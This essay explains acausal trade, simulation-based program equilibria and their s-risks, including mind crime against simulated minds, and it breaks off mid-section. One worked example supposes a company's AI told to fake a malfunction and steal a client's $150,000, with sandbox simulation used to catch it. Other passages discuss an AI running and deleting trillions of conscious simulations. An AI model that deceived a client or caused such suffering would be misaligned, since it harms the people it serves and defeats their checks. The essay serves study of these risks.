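# Surveillance and Simulated Torture as Risks of Acausal Trade between Advanced Civilisations

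## What is acausal trade, and how can simulating another agent lead to cooperation?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that have no contact, in which each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. Neither can check afterwards whether the other kept its side. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, and theorists usually apply it to civilisations too far apart for any signal ever to pass between them. On this view, an advanced civilisation could work out what others are likely to want and do, and cooperate with them based on that prediction alone.

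Nobody has observed an acausal trade. The case for it rests on philosophical argument and on theorems about computer programs that can read one another's code. The literature is small, and even the Center on Long-Term Risk, in its *Overview* of work on the idea, does not consider it a current research priority. Acausal trade still matters for s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) because a civilisation that predicts others by running models of them might run very many of them.

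### The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives nothing.

Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its act causes, so a player who follows it defects. Defecting yields 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting is better either way, the player doesn't need any information about the opponent. Two players who both reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

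If the opponent is a near-copy, such as a second instance of the same software with the same instructions, the causal argument still holds, since neither instance can affect the other. But the two will almost certainly choose alike, so it hardly ever happens that one cooperates and the other defects. Evidential decision theory takes this into account by ranking each act by the payoff the agent should expect given that it performs the act, whether or not the act causes the payoff. If p is the probability that the copy makes the same choice, the expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) for defecting. Cooperating is better once p exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. At 95%, the expected payoff is 2.85 for cooperating and 1.20 for defecting.

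The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality in 1983. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts Hofstadter's game for twenty players, each of whom can either give $2 to every other player or take $5. Each player leaves with $38 if everyone gives, but only $5 if everyone takes. Yet any single player does better by taking, whatever the others do.

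Oesterheld illustrates a weakness of evidential reasoning with an indiscreet postal worker. Before you post your answer, he tells you that he can predict the other players almost perfectly and that 18 of the 19 will take the money. Your choice is now almost no evidence of theirs, so you take the money too. If he says the same to everybody, all twenty take the money and end up poorer than if he had said nothing.

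Updateless decision theory is meant to close this gap. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything, rather than choosing the best act given what it has just learned. A policy is a rule, fixed in advance, that specifies what an agent does in every situation. In a standard test case, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays the $100 even after seeing the coin land tails. By the same logic, it ignores the postal worker and cooperates, provided it expects the other players to choose their policies in the same way.

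### From copies to civilisations out of reach

Humans rarely meet anyone whose decisions mirror their own closely enough for acausal cooperation to matter. But Oesterheld argues that the universe, if it is large enough, contains many agents who think about such problems much as we do, some of whom want different things. He imagines an agent that cares only about reducing suffering, in a region where little suffering remains. It can add 1 unit to its own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents elsewhere. Another agent, in a distant region, cares about art and interesting lives. It has plenty of both, and could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of either. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to treat its own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too.

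The correlation with any one distant agent may be weak, but Oesterheld answers that there are a great many such agents. If your cooperating makes each of a billion agents 1% more likely to cooperate, you should expect ten million more cooperators. He also considers an idealised case in which all cooperators' decisions match perfectly. Each can produce b_u units of value for itself, or b_other units for each of k cooperators drawn at random. Helping the others is better whenever k × b_other is greater than b_u, so an agent's own goals get no priority. He calls the symmetry behind this result unrealistic, so the rule is best treated as a limiting case.

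Acausal trade requires, among other things, that the other civilisations exist. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes a large or infinite universe with vast numbers of civilisations as probable, but this is an inference from cosmology, and no one has yet found a civilisation besides our own.

Each party must also be able to predict the others well enough. *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* describes a future science of how civilisations develop, which would sort them into broad clusters by their values and their willingness to trade. Its practitioners would at first have only one history to learn from, so they would test their theories by running simulations. A commenter on the essay doubts that the necessary correlation between agents' decisions exists. The commenter argues that real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory, and that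 two agents are very unlikely to use the same approximations unless they are exact copies, in which case they want the same things and have nothing to trade. Oesterheld had earlier been sceptical of a similar worry, since agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. He admits, though, that there is no agreed formal account of how decisions correlate, and without one neither side can settle how widely they do.

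Finally, each must be able to benefit the other. A civilisation that cares only about its own territory has nothing to gain from what happens beyond it. Oesterheld argues that an agent may still have reason to help a party that can do nothing in return, because its choice is also evidence about what agents that can help it will do.

### A trade with numbers

*A sketch of acausal trade in practice* uses a toy example of two civilisations, one that values happiness above everything and one that values truth. The figures that follow are invented, but Treutlein models the same reason for trading, which is that the more an agent has already spent on a goal, the less another unit of resources adds.

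Let each civilisation control 100 units of resources, and let the value it gets from a region be the square root of the units that region devotes to its goal. If each spends everything on its own goal, each gets √100 = 10 from home and nothing from abroad. If each instead devotes 36 units to the other's goal, each gets √64 = 8 from home and √36 = 6 from abroad, for a total of 14, a gain of 40%. If only one gives, the giver gets 8 and the other gets 16. The two civilisations are in a Prisoner's Dilemma because the possible results, 16, 14, 10 and 8, have the same order as its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

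The gain falls quickly as doubt about the partner grows. Let q be the happiness civilisation's probability that a partner exists and will give if it gives, and assume that no partner gives if it does not. Giving 36 units then has an expected value of 8 + 6q, compared with a certain 10 for giving nothing, so q has to exceed one third. A more doubtful pair could settle on smaller gifts. If both assign a probability of one half, the best matching gift is 20 units, for an expected value of about 11.2. At one tenth, the best gift is a single unit, and the gain is half a percent. Treutlein finds the same pattern in a fuller model, where the gains shrink roughly with the square of the belief in the other party if returns follow a square root, and more slowly if returns are logarithmic.

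The two must also choose the same terms without discussing them, and 36 units is only one of many gifts that would leave both better off. Treutlein suggests that both might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. It is unclear whether strangers with different histories would do so.

### Cooperation by simulation

An agent that relies on similarity does not have to model anyone in particular. With enough computing power it could do something more direct and run the other agent. This is simulation-based cooperation, in which an agent runs a model of another agent and acts on what the model does. (Treutlein keeps the name "acausal trade" for agreements that agents reach by simulating each other; other authors use it more widely.)

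Game theorists study the idea through games between programs. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is an outcome in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program. The earliest solution, from the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that this solution is fragile, because if another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions defect against each other, even if they differ only by a space.

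The obvious fix is to submit a program that runs the opponent's program instead of reading its text, sees what it does against yours, and does the same. But if both players submit this program, neither ever gets an answer, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without end.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the endless loop of programs simulating each other by adding a small probability ε that a program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, the program simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the result. When two of these ε-grounded programs meet, each run has a chance ε of being the last in the chain. The last run cooperates, and each earlier run copies that cooperation, back to the real decision. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 they earn 3 each.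 Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move; here the earlier rounds take place inside the simulations.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and a program always defects. In 1% of cases, its opponent cooperates without simulating it, and the program earns 5. In the other 99%, the opponent simulates the program, finds that it defects, and defects too, so the program earns 1. Its average payoff is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, far less than the 3 it could earn by cooperating. The program cannot cooperate only in the simulation, because the simulated run gets the same input as the real one.

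Two such programs are in equilibrium only if ε is small enough. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses slightly different payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) and finds that ε can be at most 2/3. If the lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/3, because above that a program gains by defecting some of the time.

The drawback of this approach is the computation it requires. Each run has a one in a hundred chance of ending the chain, so each decision sets off an average of 1/ε = 100 program runs, 99 of them simulated. About one decision in twenty sets off more than 300. A smaller ε protects better against defectors but makes the chain proportionally longer. At ε = 0.001, the defector earns only 1.004, but each decision takes an average of a thousand runs.

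In an interview with the program's inventor, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) called the long back-and-forth wasteful. Oesterheld largely agreed and suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the length of the chain at random and work out the answer without making the calls. Other programs cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will, so they don't need to run it. A civilisation that wanted to avoid the 99 simulated runs might therefore have other ways to reach the same agreement.

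With three players, each program has to simulate two opponents and starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average, or 1.98 at ε = 0.01, so the runs multiply instead of dying out. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which caps the depth of the simulations. A simulated program cannot detect how many levels of simulation lie above it, so it cannot detect that it is being simulated. Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, simulation cannot sustain every outcome that programs can sustain by comparing code. Civilisations with no contact have no obvious source of shared random numbers.

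All of these theorems concern programs that have each other's complete source code. Civilisations that cannot contact each other would have to reconstruct the equivalent of that code from general knowledge of how civilisations develop. Applying the theorems to them is therefore an analogy, and its strength depends on how accurate the reconstruction is.

### The causal decision theorist's objection

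A causal decision theorist can accept the ε-grounded program without giving up any part of their theory, because the opponent reads the code a player submits, and so the choice of program causally affects what the opponent does. Civilisations that never interact have no such causal link. What the happiness civilisation does with its 36 units has no effect on what the truth civilisation has done or will do. To a causal decision theorist, the gift therefore loses 2 units of value at home and brings nothing in return. On this view, the correlation between the two choices is no reason to give, just as the correlation between umbrellas and rain is no reason to carry an umbrella to make it rain.

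Critics of evidential reasoning usually illustrate their objection with a gene that makes people both fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Gum-chewers die more often, so the critics say evidential reasoning recommends giving up gum, even though someone who does so loses the protection and keeps the gene. Oesterheld replies that this correlation differs in kind from the one between two agents who run the same decision procedure. The gene is a common cause of the habit and the disease, whereas the agents reach the same answer as a matter of logic. He adds that a causal decision theorist who expected to be copied tomorrow would bind herself today to cooperate with the copies, because she can still influence them. But this gives her no reason to cooperate with civilisations that already exist independently of her.

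Philosophers disagree about whether causal decision theory is correct. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing a small sum. A predictor has already put a larger sum in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that box. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30% of professional philosophers took both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20% took one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. Oesterheld still finds the arguments against causal decision theory much more convincing.

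This dispute matters less to the question of harm than one might expect. Even if the causal decision theorist is right that acausal trade is irrational, a civilisation that mistakenly believed in it would still build the models and make the gifts.

### Three kinds of harm

A model good enough to predict a person or a whole society might contain minds that can suffer, in which case every extra run could add to the suffering. A program that outputs "cooperate" or "defect" presumably feels nothing, so running it a hundred times only uses electricity.

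Being modelled by others puts an agent at risk, because anyone who can predict it well enough to trade with it can also find its weaknesses. For example, a program that cooperates with everyone earns 0 against an opponent that has read its code and defects.

An agent that can predict whether another would give something up to gain a benefit can also predict whether it would do so to avoid a harm, so it could make threats as well as offers. Simulated copies give it something to harm. Treutlein notes that cooperation based on similarity involves no explicit threats, but adds that threats might still matter, as bargaining does, because what each side expects to happen without an agreement affects the terms.

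These harms can occur separately. An agent could lose everything it owns through exposure without anyone suffering inside a computer, and a threatener never has to carry out its threat if the victim gives in. Suffering could occur inside the models even if a trade goes exactly as both sides had hoped.

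## Could the simulated minds be harmed by the modelling itself?

Mind crime is the name philosophers give to wrongs done to conscious minds that exist inside a computation. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to improve its understanding of human psychology and sociology. It exposes them to various stimuli, studies their reactions and destroys them when it has nothing more to learn, much as scientists kill lab rats at the end of an experiment. Bostrom thinks the result could be equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any in history. He also thinks it would be easy to overlook, because we normally care about what happens inside a computer only if it affects something outside. (Some writers now use the term more broadly. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics What Duties Do We Owe a Sentient Digital Mind*, Nathan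 Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* applies it to the abuse and suffering of digital minds in general.)

Acausal trade requires an agent to accurately predict the behaviour of a civilisation it will never meet. Good predictions may require detailed models of the people in it, and a detailed enough model of a person may be conscious. The agent may run a great many of these models and delete each one once it has a prediction. If the models are conscious, it would cause suffering and death on a huge scale just by looking for a trading partner. Nobody has observed any of this, so the argument depends on how plausible each step is.

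### Does accurate prediction need a detailed model?

*Nonperson Predicates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares predicting people with predicting planets. The first astronomers used cycles and epicycles that looked little like the real solar system. Later ones simulated a simplified Uranus moving under gravity, so accurately that they could deduce the existence of Neptune from the remaining errors. Yudkowsky thinks it likely, but not certain, that the most accurate model of a person would similarly be a simulation detailed enough to be a person, though not necessarily the same person.

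A trading agent wants to know whether a civilisation would help strangers, which doesn't require knowing everything about anyone. It might find this out without modelling anyone's inner life, as a pollster does when forecasting an election. Programs that cooperate based on a proof don't need simulation either.

The pollster can ask real voters, but an agent with no data about aliens has to generate its own, and simulation is one way to do so. A superintelligent system might find a better way, but Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, a report for the Sentience Institute, warns against assuming that such systems will make large research simulations obsolete before anyone can build them. Detailed models therefore seem most likely when the agent knows least about its partner.

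### Would a detailed model be conscious?

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) endorse the substrate-independence thesis, which holds that any system with the right computational structures and processes can be conscious, whether it is made of neurons or silicon chips. They infer that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, though they put forward all their propositions very tentatively.

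The philosopher David Chalmers developed a well-known argument for the thesis in the 1990s. In his thought experiment, a surgeon replaces a woman's neurons one by one with chips that send the same signals. Her behaviour never changes, and she still says that she sees red and feels pain. If chips could not support consciousness, her experience would have to fade or vanish without her noticing, which Chalmers found hard to believe.

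John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough to produce understanding. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding any Chinese. Integrated information theory also conflicts with the idea that running the right program is enough for consciousness. It ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system, and an ordinary computer might have almost none of the right kind even while it simulates a brain perfectly. Bostrom and Shulman reject both views. They object that integrated information theory allows a system to have any amount of consciousness, whatever its psychological abilities. Philosophers have not settled the matter, but if Searle's side is right, modelling any number of people on a digital computer would not be mind crime.

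Even if the thesis is true, it applies only to the right kind of computation. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. It would predict a person's answers perfectly, but few people would call the table conscious. Yudkowsky argues that an accurate model of him, if asked whether it was conscious, would reply that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and seemed to have subjective experiences, for much the same reason that he would. This is persuasive only for models that reproduce his reasoning, rather than reaching his answers in some other way, such as by looking them up.

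Saad thinks that if technological progress does not halt in the next century, there is about a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, where "large" means at least tens of thousands of modelled minds. If they do become feasible, he puts the chance that people run thousands of them at about 75%, and the chance that people do so without realising that the minds are conscious at about 40%. Multiplying each of these by the 60% chance of feasibility gives about 45% and 24%. The figures are one philosopher's judgement and cover simulations for any purpose, most of which would have nothing to do with acausal trade.

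### Why trade could call for many models

An agent that wants to trade acausally cannot see its partners, so it first has to work out what kinds of civilisation exist. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists decision theory among the reasons an AI might think about alien civilisations in detail. If aliens might be simulating the AI, and the AI cares about the consequences of its simulated copies' choices, it has reason to work out who those aliens are.

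After finding a likely partner, the agent has to learn what the partner values and check how it would act. Checking takes repeated simulations because chance events affect how history unfolds. Suppose a gift is worth making only if the partner is more than one-third likely to give in return, and the true probability is 40%. If the agent estimates this probability by rerunning the partner's history with small variations, it needs a little over 200 runs before the usual 95% margin of error is smaller than the gap between 40% and one third. If the true probability is 35%, it needs more than 3,000 runs.

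Civilisations at about our stage would take few resources to study. Bostrom points out that an early superintelligence uses only a small fraction of one planet's resources, so a mature civilisation could simulate it a great many times with little of its own capacity.

### Christiano's simulated civilisations

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano worked through a plan that involves modelling on this scale. He was asking which AI systems would make acceptable successors to humanity if nobody could build one that shared human values, and one possibility was a simulated alien civilisation. Programmers would simulate a planet, restarting the simulation as often as necessary, until evolution produced a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They would then show its members the real world and hand over control. If every civilisation did this rather than accept a 10% risk of extinction,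 each would give up its own world and receive one from another civilisation.

Selfish civilisations would spoil the exchange by keeping their own world and accepting another. Christiano therefore proposes testing the simulated civilisation first, and handing over control only if its members would do the same for others who deserved it. If one civilisation in ten is willing, the programmers need ten attempts on average. To save computation, he suggests simulating only individuals and groups as they make the important decisions. He thinks one could predict what the modern human world would do without ever simulating more than 100,000 people. But ten attempts with 100,000 people each would still mean simulating a million people for one handover, not counting the animals and ancestors that evolved before them.

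The test works only if its subjects don't know about it. Christiano says they must believe they evolved naturally, so the programmers have to supply a convincing evolutionary record and sky. In the discussion of his proposal, one participant suggested probing what the aliens would do under a range of conditions. Some of these would presumably be wars and famines, since programmers would want to know whether the aliens stay kind under pressure. Nine in ten candidates would fail, and the programmers would have to decide whether to keep running them, store them or switch them off.

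Christiano called the plan implausible and did not think it was a practical way to build AI. It is a useful example because everyone involved means well, and the modelling is meant to ensure that control goes only to those who are kind.

### Are we one of the models?

If advanced civilisations model others so freely, our own world could be one of the models. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson argues that if we live in a simulation, somebody is using it for trade, though he does not claim that we do live in one. He argues that our period is the one a trader would want to simulate, because it comes just before civilisation gains the ability to lock in deals. A simulation of it would show who holds power after artificial general intelligence arrives, what they value and whether they want to trade.

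The obvious objection is that someone might simulate us for entertainment or social science. Davidson answers that the operators would still have information that traders want and would sell it. One commenter finds this weak, because people produce useful information far more often than they sell it. Another points out that operators who want entertainment might rerun an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, from which a trader would learn little about how such worlds usually turn out. Simulations might also be run after everyone has settled their trades.

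Another commenter doubts that acausal trade happens at all, since nobody has a decision theory without serious flaws to derive it from. Davidson replies that you can be confident that murder is wrong without having solved ethics, and that trade needs only some powerful agents with a suitable decision theory. The commenter still has doubts, because decision theorists worked for half a century before anyone thought of updatelessness. The commenter also suspects that trade would break down. There are too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each could only simulate a sample, and a civilisation that nobody had simulated in particular could benefit without contributing. Davidson answers that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each is also simulated about a million times, and that simulators could reward only those who are generous to their own simulations. He admits he does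 not know whether civilisations could reach such an arrangement. Simulations of our world could have many other purposes, so his claim is stronger than his argument supports, although traders could well be among the users of any such simulation.

The claim does bear on whether models can be conscious. We know that we are conscious and that many of us suffer, so if we are in a simulation, at least one simulation contains suffering minds. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, imagines 63 billion simulated humans and 7 billion real ones. Anyone who could not tell which group they were in should think it 90% likely that they were simulated. If they dismissed mind crime, they would probably be dismissing the suffering of beings like themselves. But this argument assumes that the simulated humans are conscious, which is the point in dispute.

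### How the harm grows

Oesterheld's ε-grounded program gives a rough way to estimate the harm. It runs an average of 99 simulations per decision at ε = 0.01 and 999 at ε = 0.001. The table assumes that every modelled person is conscious.

| What each run contains | Experience per decision, 99 runs | Experience per decision, 999 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A few lines of code | None | None |
| One person for one hour | 99 hours | 999 hours |
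| 100,000 people for one year | 9.9 million years | 99.9 million years |

The total depends far more on what each run contains than on the number of runs. Simulating 100,000 people for a year instead of one person for an hour multiplies the total by almost 900 million, while a tenfold cut in ε multiplies it by about ten. If you think there is only a 10% chance that the models are conscious, the expected amount is a tenth of each figure, which for a whole society is still about a million years per decision.

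Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one. Faster computers would not reduce the total, because on their view a computation that finishes in half the time contains the same experience. Someone who thinks an exact repeat adds nothing would count far fewer than 99. A careful civilisation could avoid the dispute by running the model once and reusing the answer wherever the runs would be identical.

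The figures measure experience, and not all experience is bad. Bostrom says that whether it is wrong to create conscious simulations depends largely on the conditions they live in, especially how pleasant or unpleasant their experience is. If the modelled people enjoy their hour, the remaining objection is to deleting them. Duration also matters. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 12* argues that an AI that commits mind crime only until it is mature enough to see the mistake may still do far more good than harm, whereas the harm done by one that never stops might outweigh any good it does. A civilisation that studies its partners once and then settles its trades would resemble the first AI, and one that keeps checking on them would resemble the second.

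### Coarser models and nonperson predicates

The simplest precaution is to use cruder models. They predict less well, and the gains from trade shrink as doubt about the partner grows, but a cautious civilisation might accept that. Nobody knows, though, how crude a model has to be to avoid the harm. Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that a model which represents parts of a person abstractly would not be conscious, and answers that this would be convenient but nobody knows whether it is true. Labelling part of a model "abstract" does not remove it from the computation, and the whole might still feel something.

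Yudkowsky would rather screen models before running them. A nonperson predicate is a test that always returns 1 for a program that is a person, and may return either 1 or 0 for a program that is not. A result of 0 therefore guarantees that the program is not a person, while a result of 1 means that it may or may not be one. An AI could have several of these tests and run any model for which at least one returned 0. Yudkowsky hopes that quick tests would return 0 for most models, so that the AI would need subtler ones only when it modelled people.

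It is easy to write a test that never clears a person by having it return 1 for everything, but such a test clears no models at all. Yudkowsky admitted that he had nothing better. Since nobody knows where consciousness begins, a test that must never clear a person has to reject everything above the lowest point at which consciousness might begin. That point could be very low, because many theories of consciousness, if taken literally, attribute some of it to very simple systems, as Bostrom and Shulman observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that consciousness could begin anywhere between 10 and 1,000 units of detail, and that a useful forecast of a civilisation takes 100. A safe test has to reject everything above 10, including every useful model, even if consciousness really begins at 900. A better theory of consciousness would narrow the range, but some useful models might still fall inside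 it, since a model that reasons and reacts like a person predicts well and is also likely to be a person.

Even a low error rate is hard to justify when the numbers are so large. A test that wrongly clears one person in a million would let through a million people if an AI submitted a trillion. Adding tests would make this worse, because the AI runs a model as soon as any one test clears it. Ten tests with the same error rate and independent errors would let through almost ten million people.

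A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked why the designers had to solve this problem when a friendly AI could solve it for them. The reply was that the AI would then have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Another commenter suggested a less restrictive rule that would let the AI reason about a forbidden model's general properties without running it, as long as that reasoning passes the same test. The programs that rely on proofs do something similar. This approach works for short programs, but nobody has shown that it would work for a civilisation.

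### Consent and the limits of research

Saad thinks that running a test in a simulation could be more ethical than running it outside one. It could put the outside world at less risk, cause the participants less suffering or allow them to consent. His definition of a simulation includes virtual environments with living human subjects, so a researcher studying how people behave in a disaster could recruit volunteers.

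An agent that simulates distant strangers cannot ask the originals for consent, and it cannot ask the copies before they exist. If it tells the copies about the test, they may behave differently, which is why Christiano's simulated aliens have to believe their sky is real. It could build copies that agree to anything, but their behaviour would no longer predict the strangers' behaviour. Bostrom and Shulman argue that engineered consent would not reliably protect a mind, and that people should try not to create a mind whose life will probably be wretched, even if it would be glad to exist.

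They also propose that any AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. A simulator could try to meet this standard after the test by telling its subjects the truth and giving them a good life. This would take more computation than deleting them, but it would not spoil the prediction, which the simulator would already have. It would also not undo any suffering during the test, such as living through a famine.

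Bostrom and Shulman would allow limited harm to simulated minds where the same treatment of humans or animals would be permissible. They expect such cases to be rarer for digital minds, because it may be easier to design minds that do the job without suffering. Designing such minds helps someone who needs a worker, but it is less useful to someone who needs to predict what a particular kind of stranger would do in pain or fear. To enforce such a limit, regulators might have to inspect what an AI does in its private thoughts.

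Saad's other concern is misuse. He thinks research simulations can be used for harm as well as good, and that the people who design and use them tend to underestimate this risk. The same risk would apply to models of trading partners.

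## When does being open to inspection leave an agent worse off?

Being predictable can harm an agent badly, but it can also help. An honest seller whom nobody trusts would be glad if buyers could see what she is going to do, while a poker player would not want opponents to know his next move. Surveillance here means one agent's ability to predict what another will do by running it or reading its code. The evidence on who gains from it consists of theorems about small games, illustrated with invented payoffs.

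### The simulation game

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) take an ordinary two-player game and let one player, the simulator, give up an amount c of its payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do. The simulator then makes the best reply. The simulated player does not find out whether the simulator has looked, or at least cannot react to it. If the simulator doesn't use this option, the two play the original game.

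The results concern Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy can involve chance, such as simulating with probability 5/6.

If c is very high, the simulator never looks and the game is unchanged. If somebody pays the simulator to look, so that c is negative, it always looks. The simulated player then in effect moves first, because the simulator sees that player's choice before responding. Between these extremes, the simulator often randomises between looking and not looking. It must then expect to gain exactly c from the information, since otherwise it would always look or never do so. The simulated player therefore has to stay slightly unpredictable, because the simulator would gain nothing from looking at a player whose choice it could already predict.

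### A client, a company and its AI

In the main example, a client has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company offers to let its AI manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which the client and the company split equally. But the company may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. The client expects this and declines, so neither earns anything.

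The company then shares some of the AI's source code. For $7,000, the client can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see whether it would cooperate. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with the client's first.

| The client's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then trust or walk out | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

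An arrangement in which the client always simulates the company and the company always cooperates would not be stable. If the company always cooperated, the client would save the $7,000 and trust it without simulating it, and the company would then do better to defect.

In equilibrium, each side makes the other indifferent between its options. Let d be the probability that the company defects. Trusting blindly earns the client 25(1 − d) − 100d, and simulating earns 25(1 − d) − 7. These are equal when 100d = 7, so the company defects 7% of the time. Let t be the probability that the client trusts blindly. The company earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not the client simulates, and 150t by defecting. These are equal when t = 1/6, so the client simulates with probability 5/6.

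The client's expected profit is $25,000 × 0.93 − $7,000 = $16,250, and the company's is $25,000. Both would have earned nothing without the deal. The client still loses everything about 1.2% of the time, when it trusts blindly and the company defects.

A cheaper test would not make the client test more often, because the client's 5/6 probability of testing depends only on how tempting theft is to the company. If the test cost $1,000, the company would defect only 1% of the time, and the client's profit would rise to $23,750. If it cost more than $20,000, the client could no longer make a profit and would walk out.

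The original outcome also remains an equilibrium. If the client thinks the company defects at least 72% of the time, a $7,000 test is not worth buying, so the client leaves without testing the code. Sharing the code makes a deal possible, but each side still has to expect the other to go through with it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for what they call generalised trust games, in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation if the simulated player could openly commit to an action before the other moved. Except in some games with tied payoffs, simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if simulating takes few enough resources. This is because the only obstacle to a better outcome in these games is a lack of trust in the simulated player, and simulation reduces it enough.

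### Contests and commitments

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so trust cannot make a mutually beneficial deal possible. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in these games, simulation never hurts the simulator and never benefits the simulated player. In one example, each player picks one of ten numbers. If the numbers match, the simulated player pays the simulator 1; otherwise, the simulator pays the simulated player 1. Without simulation, the simulated player wins nine times out of ten and earns 0.80 per round on average. If simulation takes few resources, the simulator simulates every time and the simulated player loses 1 every round.

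In other games only the simulated player gains. In the commitment game below, the simulator picks a row, the simulated player picks a column, and the simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with left whichever row the simulator picks. The simulator therefore picks down, and gets 2 while the column player gets 1. Free simulation adds a second equilibrium, in which the simulator always simulates the column player. There, the column player picks right, because the simulator will see this and respond with up. The simulator then gets 1 and the column player gets 2.

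The simulator loses even though looking is free and voluntary. Deciding not to look would not help, because Up is still its best reply to a player who has chosen Right. It would have to convince the other player beforehand that it was unable to look. Being visible lets the simulated player commit itself, and the same mechanism could make a threat credible.

### A password that the partner can predict

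In the example most relevant to privacy, both sides lose. An entrepreneur invites a partner to join a startup. If the partner accepts, the business succeeds and each earns 100. The partner puts the money in a savings account and protects it with a four-letter password. The entrepreneur can then leave the account alone or try to guess the password.

| What happens after the partner accepts | Entrepreneur | Partner |
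|---|---|---|
| The entrepreneur leaves the account alone | 100 | 100 |
| The entrepreneur guesses correctly | 200 | −10 |
| The entrepreneur guesses wrongly and goes to jail | −999 | 123 |

There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, and the entrepreneur would need to be about 92% sure of a guess before trying it was worth the risk of jail. Without simulation, the entrepreneur doesn't try, and the partner knows this, so they go into business.

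Now suppose the entrepreneur can simulate the partner choosing a password. Guessing the password correctly is worth 100 more to the entrepreneur than leaving the account alone, so the entrepreneur gains from any successful simulation that costs less than 100. The partner foresees the theft and declines the deal. If declining is worth 0 to each of them, both lose the 100 they would have gained from the deal, even though nothing is stolen. A promise not to look doesn't solve the problem, because the entrepreneur would gain by breaking it once the money is in the account. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

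In the trust game, the client wanted to know the company's intentions. Here the partner's intentions were already clear, and simulation reveals information that is valuable only to a thief. A simulation of the whole agent would reveal both its intentions and the information a thief wants. A government that inspected private computers would face a similar problem.

No known method can quickly determine, for every large game, whether simulation will help. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one. The problem becomes easy if simulation takes few resources and no two payoffs are equal.

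### When the simulator learns only the odds

All of these results assume that the simulator learns the exact action, even if the simulated player chooses at random. This is reasonable for a program whose random numbers come from a formula in its own code, but a program could also draw them from a physical process that nobody can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the simulator learns only the probabilities. If a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a simulator that could foresee its exact move would win every round, but one that knows only the probabilities gains no advantage.

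In their simple trust game, which resembles the first one, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and Bob sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps the $100,000. Alice can simulate the robot for $2,000. If the simulation showed her the robot's exact action, then in one equilibrium Bob would send a defecting robot 2% of the time and Alice would earn $17,600 on average.

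If she learns only the odds, cooperation breaks down in four steps:

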